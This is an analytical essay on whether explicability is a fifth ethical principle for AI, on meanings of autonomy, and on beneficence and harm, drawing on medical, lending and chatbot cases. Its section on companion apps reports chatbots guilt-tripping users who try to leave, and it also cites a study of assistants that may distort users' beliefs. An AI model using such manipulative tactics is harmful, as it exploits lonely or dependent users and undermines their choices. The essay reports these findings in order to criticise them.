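The original four principles may be enough, at least for healthcare. In *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025) screened 10,107 articles from two medical databases and kept 227 that discussed the ethical implications of AI for patients. Every issue they found fitted under at least one of the four principles. The principles came up about equally often, with 136 articles raising beneficence, 148 non-maleficence, 130 respect for autonomy and 136 justice. The researchers covered both halves of explicability without a fifth principle, placing transparency (93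 articles) under respect for autonomy and accountability (45 articles) under justice.

This is a weak test of whether four principles are enough, because Gorelik and colleagues started with the four as their coding scheme. They identified 29 more specific issues as they read and made each one a subdivision of an existing principle, so their procedure was very unlikely to produce a fifth. The articles also varied in type, with 42% being editorials and only 20% empirical studies.

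Gorelik and colleagues compared their themes with eight concerns that general frameworks for responsible AI have in common, such as privacy, security and reliability. Two themes had no match among the eight: the relationship between patients and clinicians, and the place of dignity and empathy in care. A hospital that adopted only a general AI framework could overlook both. This is a good reason for hospitals, but not for banks or police forces, to begin with medicine's own principles.

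Floridi and Cowls sorted everything under five principles, and Gorelik and colleagues did so under four. Deciding how many principles there should be therefore requires an argument about what explicability is for and what makes something a principle, not just sorting.

### The argument for a fifth principle

Floridi and Cowls divide explicability into intelligibility and accountability. They want AI to be intelligible to non-experts, such as patients, as well as to engineers.

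*AI4People's Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, a summary from EISMD, the institute behind the project, says that a fifth principle, explicability, is needed to capture the new ethical challenges of AI. Floridi and Cowls give a second reason, that explicability enables the other four principles. Most of the later dispute is about this claim.

1. For AI to do good and avoid harm, we must be able to understand what good or harm it is actually doing.
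2. For AI to support human autonomy, we must know how it would act in our place before we decide whether to let it.
3. For AI to be just, we must know whom to hold accountable when something goes badly wrong, and for that we must understand why it went wrong.
4. So AI can satisfy the other four principles only if it is explicable.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion. A hospital can find out whether a program saves lives without knowing how it works internally, by comparing patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors did not. It can learn how the program would act in a doctor's place by running it on old cases. On the third premise, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, stated in 2017 that institutions should be held responsible for decisions made by their algorithms "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the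 algorithms reach their results. The argument does show that people need good information about what a system does and who is responsible for it. An explanation of how the system works internally is one source of that information, and sometimes the best one.

### Can a means be a principle?

Critics, including Cortese and colleagues, make the more basic objection that something valuable only as a means is not a principle. Each of the original four principles stands for something that matters in its own right. If explicability matters only because it helps to achieve those things, it is a requirement that follows from the four principles. Doctors should understand how a diagnostic program goes wrong because they have a duty not to harm. They should tell a patient how they arrived at a diagnosis because her consent must be informed. They should give reasons for refusing a treatment because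 she is entitled, as a matter of justice, to challenge an unfair refusal.

The history of bioethics supports the critics. The Belmont commissioners thought informed consent essential, but they classed it as an application of respect for persons, not as a separate principle. Each additional principle also creates potential conflicts with all the others. And Beauchamp and Childress hold that their principles belong to a morality shared by all morally serious people, which is hard to claim for a norm about software.

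Defenders of explicability reply that a principle does not have to name an ultimate end. On an older reading of principlism, the four principles are "mid-level", between general moral theories and clinical decisions. They are justified because a Kantian and a utilitarian can both accept them and a doctor can use them. Explicability could qualify in the same way, since proponents of almost any moral theory will agree that people cannot be responsible for preventing harms they have no means of detecting. Joseph DeMarco's "mutuality principle" is a limited precedent. It requires people to look for ways of advancing all the basic values together when the four principles conflict. Because it concerns the other four, it cannot be derived from any one of them. However, most bioethicists still work with only four principles.

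Doctors are often opaque too, which is a further difficulty for the defenders. An experienced radiologist may see that something is wrong with a scan and be unable to say how she knows. If explicability is a principle of medicine, she seems to violate it regularly, but applying it only to machines looks like a double standard. One answer is that people can examine the training, professional norms and habits that shaped her judgement, even when she can't describe it herself, whereas a neural network has no comparable background. Examining that background helps explain why a profession tends to make certain mistakes, but it is much less useful for finding out why a particular radiologist missed a particular tumour.

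The two sides agree that doctors should not rely blindly on software, but their dispute over whether explicability is a separate principle matters in practice. If explicability follows from the other four principles, a hospital that can satisfy those four in some other way does not need it. Treating it as a principle in its own right means that a lack of explanation always counts against a system, however well the system performs.

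### Robbins's objections

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins rejects the principle for different reasons. He argues that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it might do, not from what makes it. Someone refused a loan deserves reasons whether a person or a program refused it. He also points out that many uses of AI carry little risk, so requiring all AI to be explicable would deprive people of useful systems for no good reason.

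These objections apply to a blanket rule, which the EU expert group had already avoided. Under its guidelines, the degree of explicability required depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The EU's later AI Act likewise imposes stricter duties for riskier systems.

The "catch" in Robbins's title is harder to answer. He argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. A bank that knows this can write the considerations into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. A principle of explicability would therefore make AI redundant.

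Knowing which reasons are unacceptable is much easier than knowing how to combine the acceptable ones. A bank may be certain that it should consider an applicant's debts and ignore her religion, but have no idea how to weigh those debts against her income, her savings and twenty other facts. Machine learning can help with the weighing, and an explanation can then show whether religion influenced the result. To check this, the bank needs only a list of unacceptable reasons.

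Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, gives reasons to doubt that explanations can do even this much. He considers methods that explain a single output after the fact, including two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to the result. A lender would probably not give its model an applicant's race, but the model could find a proxy for race in some combination of address, name and other details that nobody has thought to look for. The explanation would then list innocent-looking inputs. Such an explanation is also hard to check, because it describes in familiar terms patterns that people cannot express themselves, so they cannot compare the description with the original. Robbins compares the practice to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without letting the two committees talk. He also cites an experiment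 in which people with advanced mathematical training used SHAP explanations to classify cases. The explanations confused them, and they did no better than people who had no explanations.

Robbins thinks that an explanation has no ethical value when the user can check the output independently. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, the doctor will take a biopsy, which settles the question. This argument works for positive results, but when the program classifies a mole as harmless, the doctor may well not take a biopsy, and a missed cancer is more dangerous than a false alarm. Showing her what the program based its result on might prompt her to look again.

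He is less opposed to explicability than he first appears. He criticises explanations added to an opaque model afterwards, but his criticism does not cover models that are readable from the start, such as a decision tree whose branches anyone can follow. Where people need to understand a decision, he recommends avoiding opaque models altogether, which is a stricter demand on a lender than most AI ethics guidelines make.

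### A prima facie duty

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, notes that Floridi and his colleagues never say how binding the principle of explicability is, so it could be an absolute requirement or a mere recommendation. As a compromise, he suggests treating it as a prima facie duty, one that good reasons can override, as Beauchamp and Childress treat their four principles. Those who build, commission and regulate algorithms would have a duty to make them explicable when the algorithms assess people in ways that matter to their lives, as in hiring, lending or sentencing. A more accurate diagnosis may justify using an opaque program, and so may an emergency that leaves no time for explanations. Privacy may also override the duty, since a full account of why an employer rejected someone might reveal private information.

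Cheon also asks who should receive the explanation. According to him, Robbins would give it only to the person who uses the algorithm, because a rejected applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income can't tell whether that was a fair ground for refusal. Cheon replies that a loan officer needs an explanation to decide for herself whether to accept the program's recommendation, while the applicant needs one to know whether her trust in the process is justified, even if she must get advice to use it. It would be odd to tell a patient nothing about her diagnosis because she had never studied medicine.

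The proposal clarifies how strong the duty is, but not whether explicability belongs on the list of basic principles, since a prima facie duty can still derive from other duties. Cheon himself describes explicability as instrumental to more fundamental values such as autonomy and trustworthiness, which is largely what the critics say.

### Drugs that work by unknown mechanisms

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked it out in 1971. Doctors who prescribed it in the meantime were not acting unethically. The philosopher Alex John London, whose 2019 article Cheon discusses, argues on similar grounds that it is a mistake to put explanation ahead of reliability in medical AI, and that doctors may use a reliably accurate program without knowing how it works.

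Cheon accepts the example. If trials have proved a pill safe and effective, and people know when to take it and when not to, he sees no need to explain its mechanism. This is a significant concession, because he is saying that no demand for an explanation arises, rather than that the pill's benefits outweigh a duty to explain it. We would expect this if explicability derives from the other principles, and it counts against the view that a lack of explanation is always a reason against a treatment.

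The comparison assumes that someone has tested the program as thoroughly as the drug. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the more readable models had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. This was true in the records because the hospitals had given asthmatic patients especially intensive care. A hospital that followed the model would have sent home some of the patients in the greatest danger. Checking the predictions against more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because those records had the same pattern. The researchers found it by reading the model, and then decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have contained similar errors that they could not see.

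A randomised trial could also have revealed the problem, but only after patients had been harmed. London's argument therefore holds for a program that has been through trials like those for a new drug. Being able to read the model is an important safeguard when developers have tested it only on old records.

Loans and prison sentences also differ from pills in that they involve judging a person. Cheon argues that reliability is not enough where due process matters, because people expect decisions about them to be fair as well as accurate. An auditor can check some aspects of fairness without looking inside the model, for instance by comparing how often it rejects men and women with similar finances. But that comparison would not tell an applicant that the bank had rejected her because of somebody else's unpaid debt. She needs to know why the bank refused her to contest the decision.

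The drug example counts only against intelligibility, the half of explicability that concerns how a system works. For decades nobody could explain how aspirin worked, but the company that made it and the doctors who prescribed it were known, and they were still accountable for what the drug did.

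## Autonomy, from informed consent to control over machines

Explaining to a loan applicant why a bank refused her gives her no say in whether software should score her at all. Whether she should have that say is a question of respect for autonomy, which in medicine mainly protects a patient's choices about her own treatment. Writers of AI ethics guidelines use "autonomy" for several other things, including control over data and limits on what machines may do unsupervised.

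### What makes a choice autonomous

In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their book, Beauchamp and Childress argue that a person chooses autonomously if she acts intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences that determine what she does. An act is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. They require only a substantial degree of each, because people almost never understand a decision completely or make it free of all influence. How much is enough depends on the decision, and may differ between agreeing to surgery and choosing a university.

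The principle requires doctors not to control their patients, and also to give them information, check that they have understood it, and help them decide.

Informed consent applies these conditions to a treatment or a study. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) divides it into seven elements. The patient must be competent and decide voluntarily. The doctor must disclose the material information, meaning what a reasonable patient needs to choose, and recommend a plan. The patient must understand the information and the plan, decide in favour of the plan, and authorise the doctor to carry it out.

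Doctors have often left out the last step, the patient's agreement. In a 1982 survey of American doctors, only 26% mentioned permission, consent or agreement when asked what informed consent meant to them. Most seem to have thought it meant giving patients information.

Beauchamp and Faden also point out that "informed consent" can mean either that a patient has autonomously authorised something or merely that she has given an approval that satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may do the first without being legally able to do the second. Consent can also be legally valid but essentially meaningless, as it was in Madrigal v. Quilligan, an American lawsuit by women whom doctors had sterilised. According to The Ethics Centre's *Big thinkers Thomas Beauchamp James Childress*, the women mainly spoke Spanish, and hospital staff had them sign consent forms in English as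 they were about to have emergency caesareans.

### Consent forms that nobody reads

Like those forms, most online consent satisfies a rule without showing that anyone understood what they agreed to. In a typical case, Facebook relied on its Data Use Policy as consent for the emotional contagion experiment. One objection is that if hardly anyone reads such documents, asking for consent only shifts responsibility onto the person who clicked.

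The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes several replies. Some philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. If a doctor explains a treatment clearly and the patient doesn't bother to listen, the doctor is hardly to blame. However, a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should explain it again, and that duty would be hard to justify if the opportunity were all that mattered. Others argue that disclosure is useful even when few people read it, because anyone who suspects abuse can look up what the institution promised.

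These are good reasons to publish a privacy policy, but not to treat a click as permission. A fair opportunity to understand has to be realistic, and nobody has time to study the terms of every service they use. Beauchamp and Childress allow that a patient who signs an unread form may be autonomously choosing to trust her doctor, though she has not authorised the particular procedure. Even this weaker kind of consent makes more sense with a doctor, who has a professional duty to put the patient first, than with a company that has no such duty.

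### Four things called autonomy

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found freedom or autonomy in 34 of 84 AI ethics guidelines. Some of these guidelines discussed people's ability to withdraw consent to the use of their data, and others discussed freedom from manipulation, surveillance or technological experiments. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, notes that some policy documents do not define autonomy. The EU expert group used the term mainly to rule out unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation, while other bodies emphasised people's power to make decisions.

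| Meaning | What it requires | Whose choices it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Control over one's data | People can agree to the use of their data, and later withdraw | The person the data describe |
| Human oversight | Someone can review and overrule an automated decision | Usually those of the organisation's staff |
| Freedom from manipulation | Systems do not exploit people's weaknesses to steer them | The user |
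| Limits on the machine's autonomy | People keep certain decisions and can switch the system off | The operator, and indirectly everyone affected |

A measure that protects one kind of autonomy may do nothing for another. Prunkl observes that protecting voters from online manipulation takes entirely different measures from giving passengers control over a driverless car. She distinguishes two dimensions of autonomy, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs and values are their own and not the product of manipulation. Agency means that the person can act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options.

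Machine autonomy means operating without human control, which is different from the autonomy of a person. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, Prunkl asks whether autonomous machines threaten human autonomy. They do not necessarily threaten it. A lift without an operator still takes passengers to the floor they choose, and a recommendation system can manipulate millions of users even under close supervision. Some limits on machine autonomy are about preventing harm, which is closer to non-maleficence. For example, the House of Lords committee wanted AI never to be given the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people.

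### Deciding what to delegate

In Floridi and Cowls's decide-to-delegate model, people need a good reason to hand a decision to a machine, such as the machine making better decisions, and must in principle be able to take it back. Their example is a pilot who can turn off the autopilot and regain full control.

Patients delegate decisions in medicine too. Beauchamp and Childress discuss a survey of 800 Americans aged 65 or over, in which 65% of European Americans and 60% of African Americans thought the patient should decide about life support. Only 41% of Mexican Americans and 28% of Korean Americans agreed, and both groups tended to want the family to decide. Beauchamp and Childress think this is compatible with their principle of respect for autonomy, because people have a right to choose but no duty to. A patient who leaves the decision to her family may be choosing autonomously, and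 her doctor should ask what she prefers instead of guessing from her background.

The pilot is an unusually favourable example because he knows how to fly and usually has time to take over. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a dilemma for highly autonomous systems, which typically work faster than people can react. Slowing them down would make supervision possible but would make them much less valuable. For critical infrastructure, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) recommends more machine autonomy only where operators can monitor and interrupt the system and take control in time.

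People also need to know when to take over. Buijsman and colleagues (2025) analysed medical, financial and educational cases, and argue that AI systems often lack reliable signs of failure and that users' values may shift without their noticing. Taking over also requires skill. A doctor who has not read a scan unaided for ten years may be unable to overrule the software well, even if free to do so.

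The model is vaguest about who does the delegating. A pilot delegates his own task, but hospitals and banks delegate decisions about other people, who may not know and have no way to take the decision back.

### A scan sorted without the patient's knowledge

Suppose a hospital uses software to move brain scans with a suspected bleed to the front of the queue. A radiologist eventually reads every scan. One patient, who hasn't been told about the software, has a small bleed that it misses, so she waits four hours instead of twenty minutes.

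The hospital used the patient's scan for her own care, a radiologist read it, and nobody manipulated her, so she has little to complain about under most of the meanings of autonomy in AI ethics guidelines. But the radiologist oversaw only the diagnosis, not the delay that put her at risk. She also didn't consent to the software, because she didn't know it existed.

It is less clear that the hospital needed her consent. A nurse could also have misjudged her place in the queue, and hospitals do not ask patients to consent to a nurse sorting them. Still, an example from Beauchamp and Childress should make hospitals cautious about treating sorting as a minor administrative matter. Many teaching hospitals have let medical students practise pelvic examinations on women under anaesthetic, and some directors of training programmes said the women had agreed to this by giving general consent on admission.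 The examinations carried little medical risk, but many women regarded them as a violation. Few patients are likely to feel as strongly about sorting software, but a hospital will not learn whether they object unless it tells them about it.

Official guidance stops short of requiring that patients always be told about AI used in their care. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, a report for the Council of Europe, Mittelstadt (2021) argues that a system talking directly to patients should identify itself as artificial. He finds it harder to decide whether doctors and hospitals should always disclose their use of AI. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025) recommends telling patients about AI "where possible" and letting them refuse it "where feasible". The experts in one consensus exercise first stated that patients must always know when AI is being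 used on their health and have a choice about it. According to *Changes Made After the Last Delphi Survey Round*, they then added "whenever reasonable" to reflect the realities of clinical practice. Such qualifications make sense on a busy ward, but they let hospitals decide when their duty to inform patients and offer them a choice applies.

Where patients cannot refuse AI because it is built into the whole system, the WMA wants hospitals to keep patients' data anonymous and untraceable. This replaces one kind of autonomy with another, because anonymity protects a patient's data but gives her no choice about how the hospital treats her.

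The WMA also proposes "consent for governance" for cases where patients cannot be expected to understand the technology. Instead of authorising each system, patients would place justified trust in their doctors, hospitals and regulators. This resembles signing a form unread because one trusts one's doctor, and it can be a real choice if patients know that AI is being used.

HIV testing may be the best model for the sorting software. In 2006 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended testing patients routinely unless they refused. Beauchamp and Childress think such a policy can be justified, and that notifying people improves it. A hospital could tell patients that software sorts the scans and let them opt out, even if opting out meant a longer wait. If the hospital later let the software clear scans without a radiologist reading them, it would be delegating the diagnosis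 itself, and the case for asking explicit permission would be much stronger.

### A loan applicant with no alternative

Suppose a woman applies for a loan at a bank that scores every applicant with software, as does every other lender that would consider her. The bank tells her this, explains the main factors clearly and asks her to tick a box. She understands the explanation and ticks the box.

The applicant lacks an alternative, rather than information as the patient did. Her agreement may still meet all three of Beauchamp and Childress's conditions, because she acted intentionally, with understanding and without coercion. Walker (2008), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, quotes their definition of coercion as the intentional use of a "credible and severe threat of harm or force". The bank made no such threat; it only declined to lend without a score. Beauchamp and Childress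 mention limitations that prevent meaningful choice, but their example is inadequate understanding, not a shortage of options. Prunkl's account fits the case better because it makes meaningful options part of agency.

A ticked consent box cannot justify credit scoring, so the bank has to justify it in some other way, for example by showing that the scores are accurate and fair and that applicants can contest mistakes. But a bank has good reason to ask whether a borrower will repay, and autonomy doesn't give applicants a right to a loan without a score, just as it doesn't give a patient a right to jump the queue for an organ.

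Human oversight is the remaining option, because control over her data and the decide-to-delegate model do little to help the applicant. She cannot withdraw her data without withdrawing her application, and only the bank, which delegated the decision, can reverse the delegation.

### Overseers who defer and overseers who interfere

Developers and governments often offer a "human in the loop" as reassurance. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises them for paying too little attention to what this person is supposed to do. The EU's AI Act at least requires oversight of high-risk systems to be effective, but that is difficult to achieve. People tend to trust a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). *Human-controllable AI* warns that this bias can turn oversight into a formality, with supervisors no longer exercising independent judgement.

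An overseer who does intervene may make an accurate system worse. Suppose the bank's software decides 90 of every 100 applications correctly, and a loan officer overrules ten of its decisions. If she picks the ten at random, she will reverse, on average, nine correct decisions and fix one mistake, leaving 82 correct. When the only options are yes and no, overruling improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled decisions were wrong. Reaching that proportion becomes harder as the software improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find.

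The calculation is a strong argument against having officers second-guess the software when they have no more information than it does. An officer can do much better if she knows something missing from the software's data, such as that the unpaid debt on file belongs to the applicant's brother, and the applicant is the person most likely to tell her. A review that applicants can request and support with evidence is therefore more useful than an officer's signature on every decision. It also gives applicants some influence over the result, whereas routine approval protects only the bank's control over its software.

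Another defence of oversight is that it keeps a person responsible. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they have enough time to examine the decision and enough authority to change it. Otherwise they take the blame for decisions that the bank's software makes.

### A user who depends on a chatbot

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. Suppose a lonely woman talks to one for hours every night. She chose to install the app, and she knows the chatbot is software. She often says goodbye and then stays for another hour.

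De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model pose as a user on six popular apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion's reply used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. One reply was "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave".

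In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after they had said goodbye by up to fourteen times. That is the largest effect, and it comes from controlled chats, so it is a poor guide to how long a dependent user would stay. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, accounted for the effect, which undermines the defence that people stay because they enjoy the chat.

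Not every influence is controlling. Freedom from control comes in degrees, so the same message can undermine one person's choice but not another's. Most adults can ignore a chatbot that claims to have one more thing to tell them, but a lonely user may find it much harder.

General-purpose assistants can also affect people's autonomy, even when they don't plead with users to stay. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate whether 1.5 million conversations with Claude could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Some of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The study mostly measured potential rather than actual distortion, because transcripts rarely show what users did next. In some cases, though, users sent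 personal messages drafted by Claude and later expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues do not regard deferring to an assistant as wrong in itself, but they found that users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than of conversations in general. A company therefore cannot use high ratings as evidence that it respects its users' autonomy, and training its models to earn them may even make the problem worse.

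The woman's nightly return also raises a problem for the three conditions. Walker argues that they overlook people who fail to govern themselves even though they understand the situation and nobody controls them. Her example is William, who fully intends to do the exercises that will preserve his ability to walk but never does them. A user who resolves every morning to talk to her companion less, and fails every night, seems to be in a similar position.

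Beauchamp and Childress reject theories under which a choice is autonomous only if the person, on reflection, endorses the desire behind it. Such theories would disqualify many ordinary choices, such as buying a snack without ever having thought about wanting it. They could also give companies and governments an excuse to overrule people for their own good. Walker herself concedes that better accounts of autonomy will not tell doctors which choices to honour.

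Reflective endorsement is more useful for judging a product than for overruling its users. Prunkl recommends asking users whether they endorse their decisions after reflection, instead of only observing what they do. If many of them regret the extra hour, the company should change how its companions respond to goodbyes, but nobody has to stop the woman from talking. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework with a checklist, includes some measures of this kind, such as having organisations collect complaints about manipulation and set criteria for distinguishing it from legitimate influence. The checklist also includes regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI system, which would not help this woman much because she already knows.

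Stricter rules have drawbacks. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, oppose removing emotional language from all chatbots, partly because companion chatbots have in documented cases reduced suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. They also oppose relying only on lists of vulnerable groups, such as children and people with a psychiatric diagnosis, since a recently bereaved man of forty might not be on any list. They propose that systems respond to warning signs in the conversation, such as a user who increasingly hands over important choices. This could protect people whom a list would miss, but it requires software to monitor intimate conversations for signs of dependence, which is difficult to reconcile with users' control over their data.

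### The isolated individual

Critics also argue that respect for autonomy assumes a person who reasons alone, without emotions, relatives or a community. Xu and colleagues therefore begin with vulnerability. They think that all people depend on others and that the self-sufficient user is a poor starting point for ethics.

Beauchamp and Childress reply that a person can autonomously accept the authority of a church or a doctor, as the Jehovah's Witness does when he refuses blood. They do not object to "relational" accounts of autonomy, which emphasise how relationships shape people's desires and abilities, as long as those accounts keep the main features of their own analysis. They would deal with oppressive relationships largely under other principles, especially justice.

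This answer works well for patients who defer to their families, but less well where one person's consent affects somebody else. For example, a user may paste a friend's messages into a chatbot and ask what kind of person he is. Sharma and colleagues found assistants calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic" in such conversations. The user can consent to sharing her own messages, but she cannot consent for her friend, who will probably never know that she shared his.

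Individual choice is also weak when everyone faces the same system. If the loan applicant refuses to be scored, she goes without a loan and the lenders carry on as before. Only a regulator, or many customers acting together, could give her the option of a lender that decides without a score.

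## Beneficence and non-maleficence, or whose good and whose harm

When people cannot realistically refuse an AI system, such as one that scores their credit, whoever runs it has to show that its benefits outweigh its harms. Doctors usually weigh benefit against harm for a single patient, who receives both, but an AI system often benefits one person and harms another.

### Two duties towards one patient

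Non-maleficence forbids harmful actions, while beneficence requires people to help others. Gillon separates the two on the grounds that we must harm nobody but need not help everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* adds a legal reason, which is that moral rules against harming people can justify legal punishment, while rules about helping them rarely do. The philosopher Bernard Gert holds that helping is only an ideal, except for people in special roles such as doctors. On a more common view, a person must help someone who faces a serious loss if the help is necessary, likely to work, and only a small burden on the helper compared with the benefit.

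To further protect research subjects, the Belmont Report called for ethics committees to see data on a study's risks and benefits, and on other ways of getting the same benefits. It also held that researchers should not let subjects consent to more risk than the expected benefits warrant, so consent does not replace weighing the risks against the benefits.

"First, do no harm" is not enough to guide a doctor, who could obey it by never treating anyone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, estimated how dangerous that would be. They took 100 cases in which doctors had asked a specialist for written advice, made variants of them, and had a panel of doctors rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. An AI system made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a needed one. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that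 could have caused severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Recommending nothing at all would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, yet it would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful recommendations.

### Wider harms and wider benefits

AI ethics guidelines apply both principles far beyond the patient. Floridi and Cowls found that non-maleficence now covers privacy, misuse and even an arms race. Some of these harms differ from medical injuries. A person whose records leak may never find out, and when a criminal misuses a system, the criminal does the harm, not the developer.

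Preventing misuse fits awkwardly under non-maleficence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preventing harm usually falls under beneficence, the less strict duty. Guidelines that move it to non-maleficence therefore impose a stricter duty on developers than we impose on bystanders. This is reasonable when the developer supplied the means of harm, but much less so when a criminal could have done the same damage with a search engine.

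Catastrophic risks are even less like the risks patients face in a clinic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An ethics committee could not identify the potential victims of such a weapon in advance, let alone ask them to accept the risk.

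*AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) sorted 150 AI incidents from 2010 to 2021 by type of problem, counting some under more than one type. Poor performance was the most common (48 cases), followed by racial discrimination (38) and danger to physical safety (32). Privacy accounted for 12 and illegal or unethical use for 11. These counts probably understate privacy violations, which people often fail to notice, and they end before chatbots became popular. Still, they suggest that a guideline about avoiding harm should first address whether the system works.

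Beneficence has also widened to include future generations and, in the Montreal Declaration, "all sentient creatures", which includes animals. A patient's own view partly determines whether a treatment did her good, and her doctor can ask for it. Future generations cannot be asked, so a company that claims to serve them is unlikely to be contradicted.

### Frankenstein or his monster

Floridi and Cowls discuss whether to guard against the developers of AI or the technology itself, and compare this to choosing between Frankenstein and his monster. Of the documents they compared, the Montreal Declaration tells developers to work against the risks of their inventions, while the one from the Partnership on AI calls for the technology itself to operate "within secure constraints".

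For now, duties have to fall on people and organisations, because only they can answer for breaking them. "The system must not cause harm" is still a useful design requirement because engineers can test for it, as Wu and colleagues did. But testing prevents harm only if someone is responsible for acting on a failed test.

That job could belong to the developer, the organisation that deploys the system or the person who uses it. In a hospital, the developer knows how it built and tested the software, the hospital can check the results for its own patients, and the doctor can examine the patient in front of her. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, points out a danger in sharing responsibility this way. If a doctor follows the software and the patient does badly, the blame can spread among the doctor, the hospital and the vendor. If she rejects its advice and the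 patient does badly, she may look reckless. She therefore has a reason to follow advice she believes will harm her patient.

Developers can also try to limit their duty by describing the product narrowly. OpenAI's January 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, stated that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. The warning is fair, but it does not release OpenAI from responsibility for uses it can plainly foresee. Someone who describes a severe asthma attack to a chatbot may have told nobody else, and advising her to go to hospital takes almost no effort. That meets the usual conditions for a duty to help, even if the company is not her doctor.

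An AI system can harm people who do not use it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of people using AI to make sexual images of others without consent. The victim gains nothing from the image generator and has no contract with the company that built it. Companies have less reason to prevent harms they do not pay for, so a duty not to harm matters most for people who are not their customers.

### Less harm in total, more for some

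An invented example shows how the principles can conflict. An emergency department treats 10,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 need an interpreter. Nurses decide who is seen first, and 2% of patients in each group suffer serious harm because they wait too long. The hospital then tries software that ranks patients using typed notes. The rate of harm falls to 1% for patients who don't need an interpreter, but rises to 3% for those who do, whose notes are less detailed.

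| Patients | Harmed, nurses only | Harmed, software for all | Harmed, software only for those who need no interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 who need no interpreter | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 1,000 who need an interpreter | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 120 | 110 |

If the hospital had to choose between nurses only and software for all, beneficence towards patients as a whole would favour the software, which spares 80 people on balance. Beneficence towards one patient who needs an interpreter would count against it, since it raises her risk by half without benefiting her. Non-maleficence would also count against it, because the hospital's decision would harm at least ten people who would otherwise have been safe. But that duty is prima facie, and sparing 90 people might outweigh it. A separate objection, based on justice, is that the extra harm falls entirely on one group.

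The arrangement in the last column avoids most of this conflict. If nurses keep ranking the patients who need interpreters, fewer people are harmed than under either of the other arrangements, and neither group is worse off than before. This is why the Belmont commissioners' request for alternatives is useful. The conflict would return if staff could not tell in advance which patients the software would misjudge. A hospital that recorded only the totals would see harm fall from 200 to 120 and would not notice the problem.

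### A benefit tested on 106,000 women

Swedish researchers tested a medical AI system much as they would a new drug. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, the AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

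Some women therefore lost a second reader, which might have harmed them. The main outcome was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often more aggressive than those found at screening. The researchers would conclude that AI was no worse only if they could rule out a 20% rise. They found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial met its safety standard but did not show that AI reduces these cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless reported the 12% as an established reduction.

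Detection improved more clearly. Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, with about the same rate of false alarms. For women with extremely dense breasts, the figures were 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). In an interim analysis in 2023, AI had already cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

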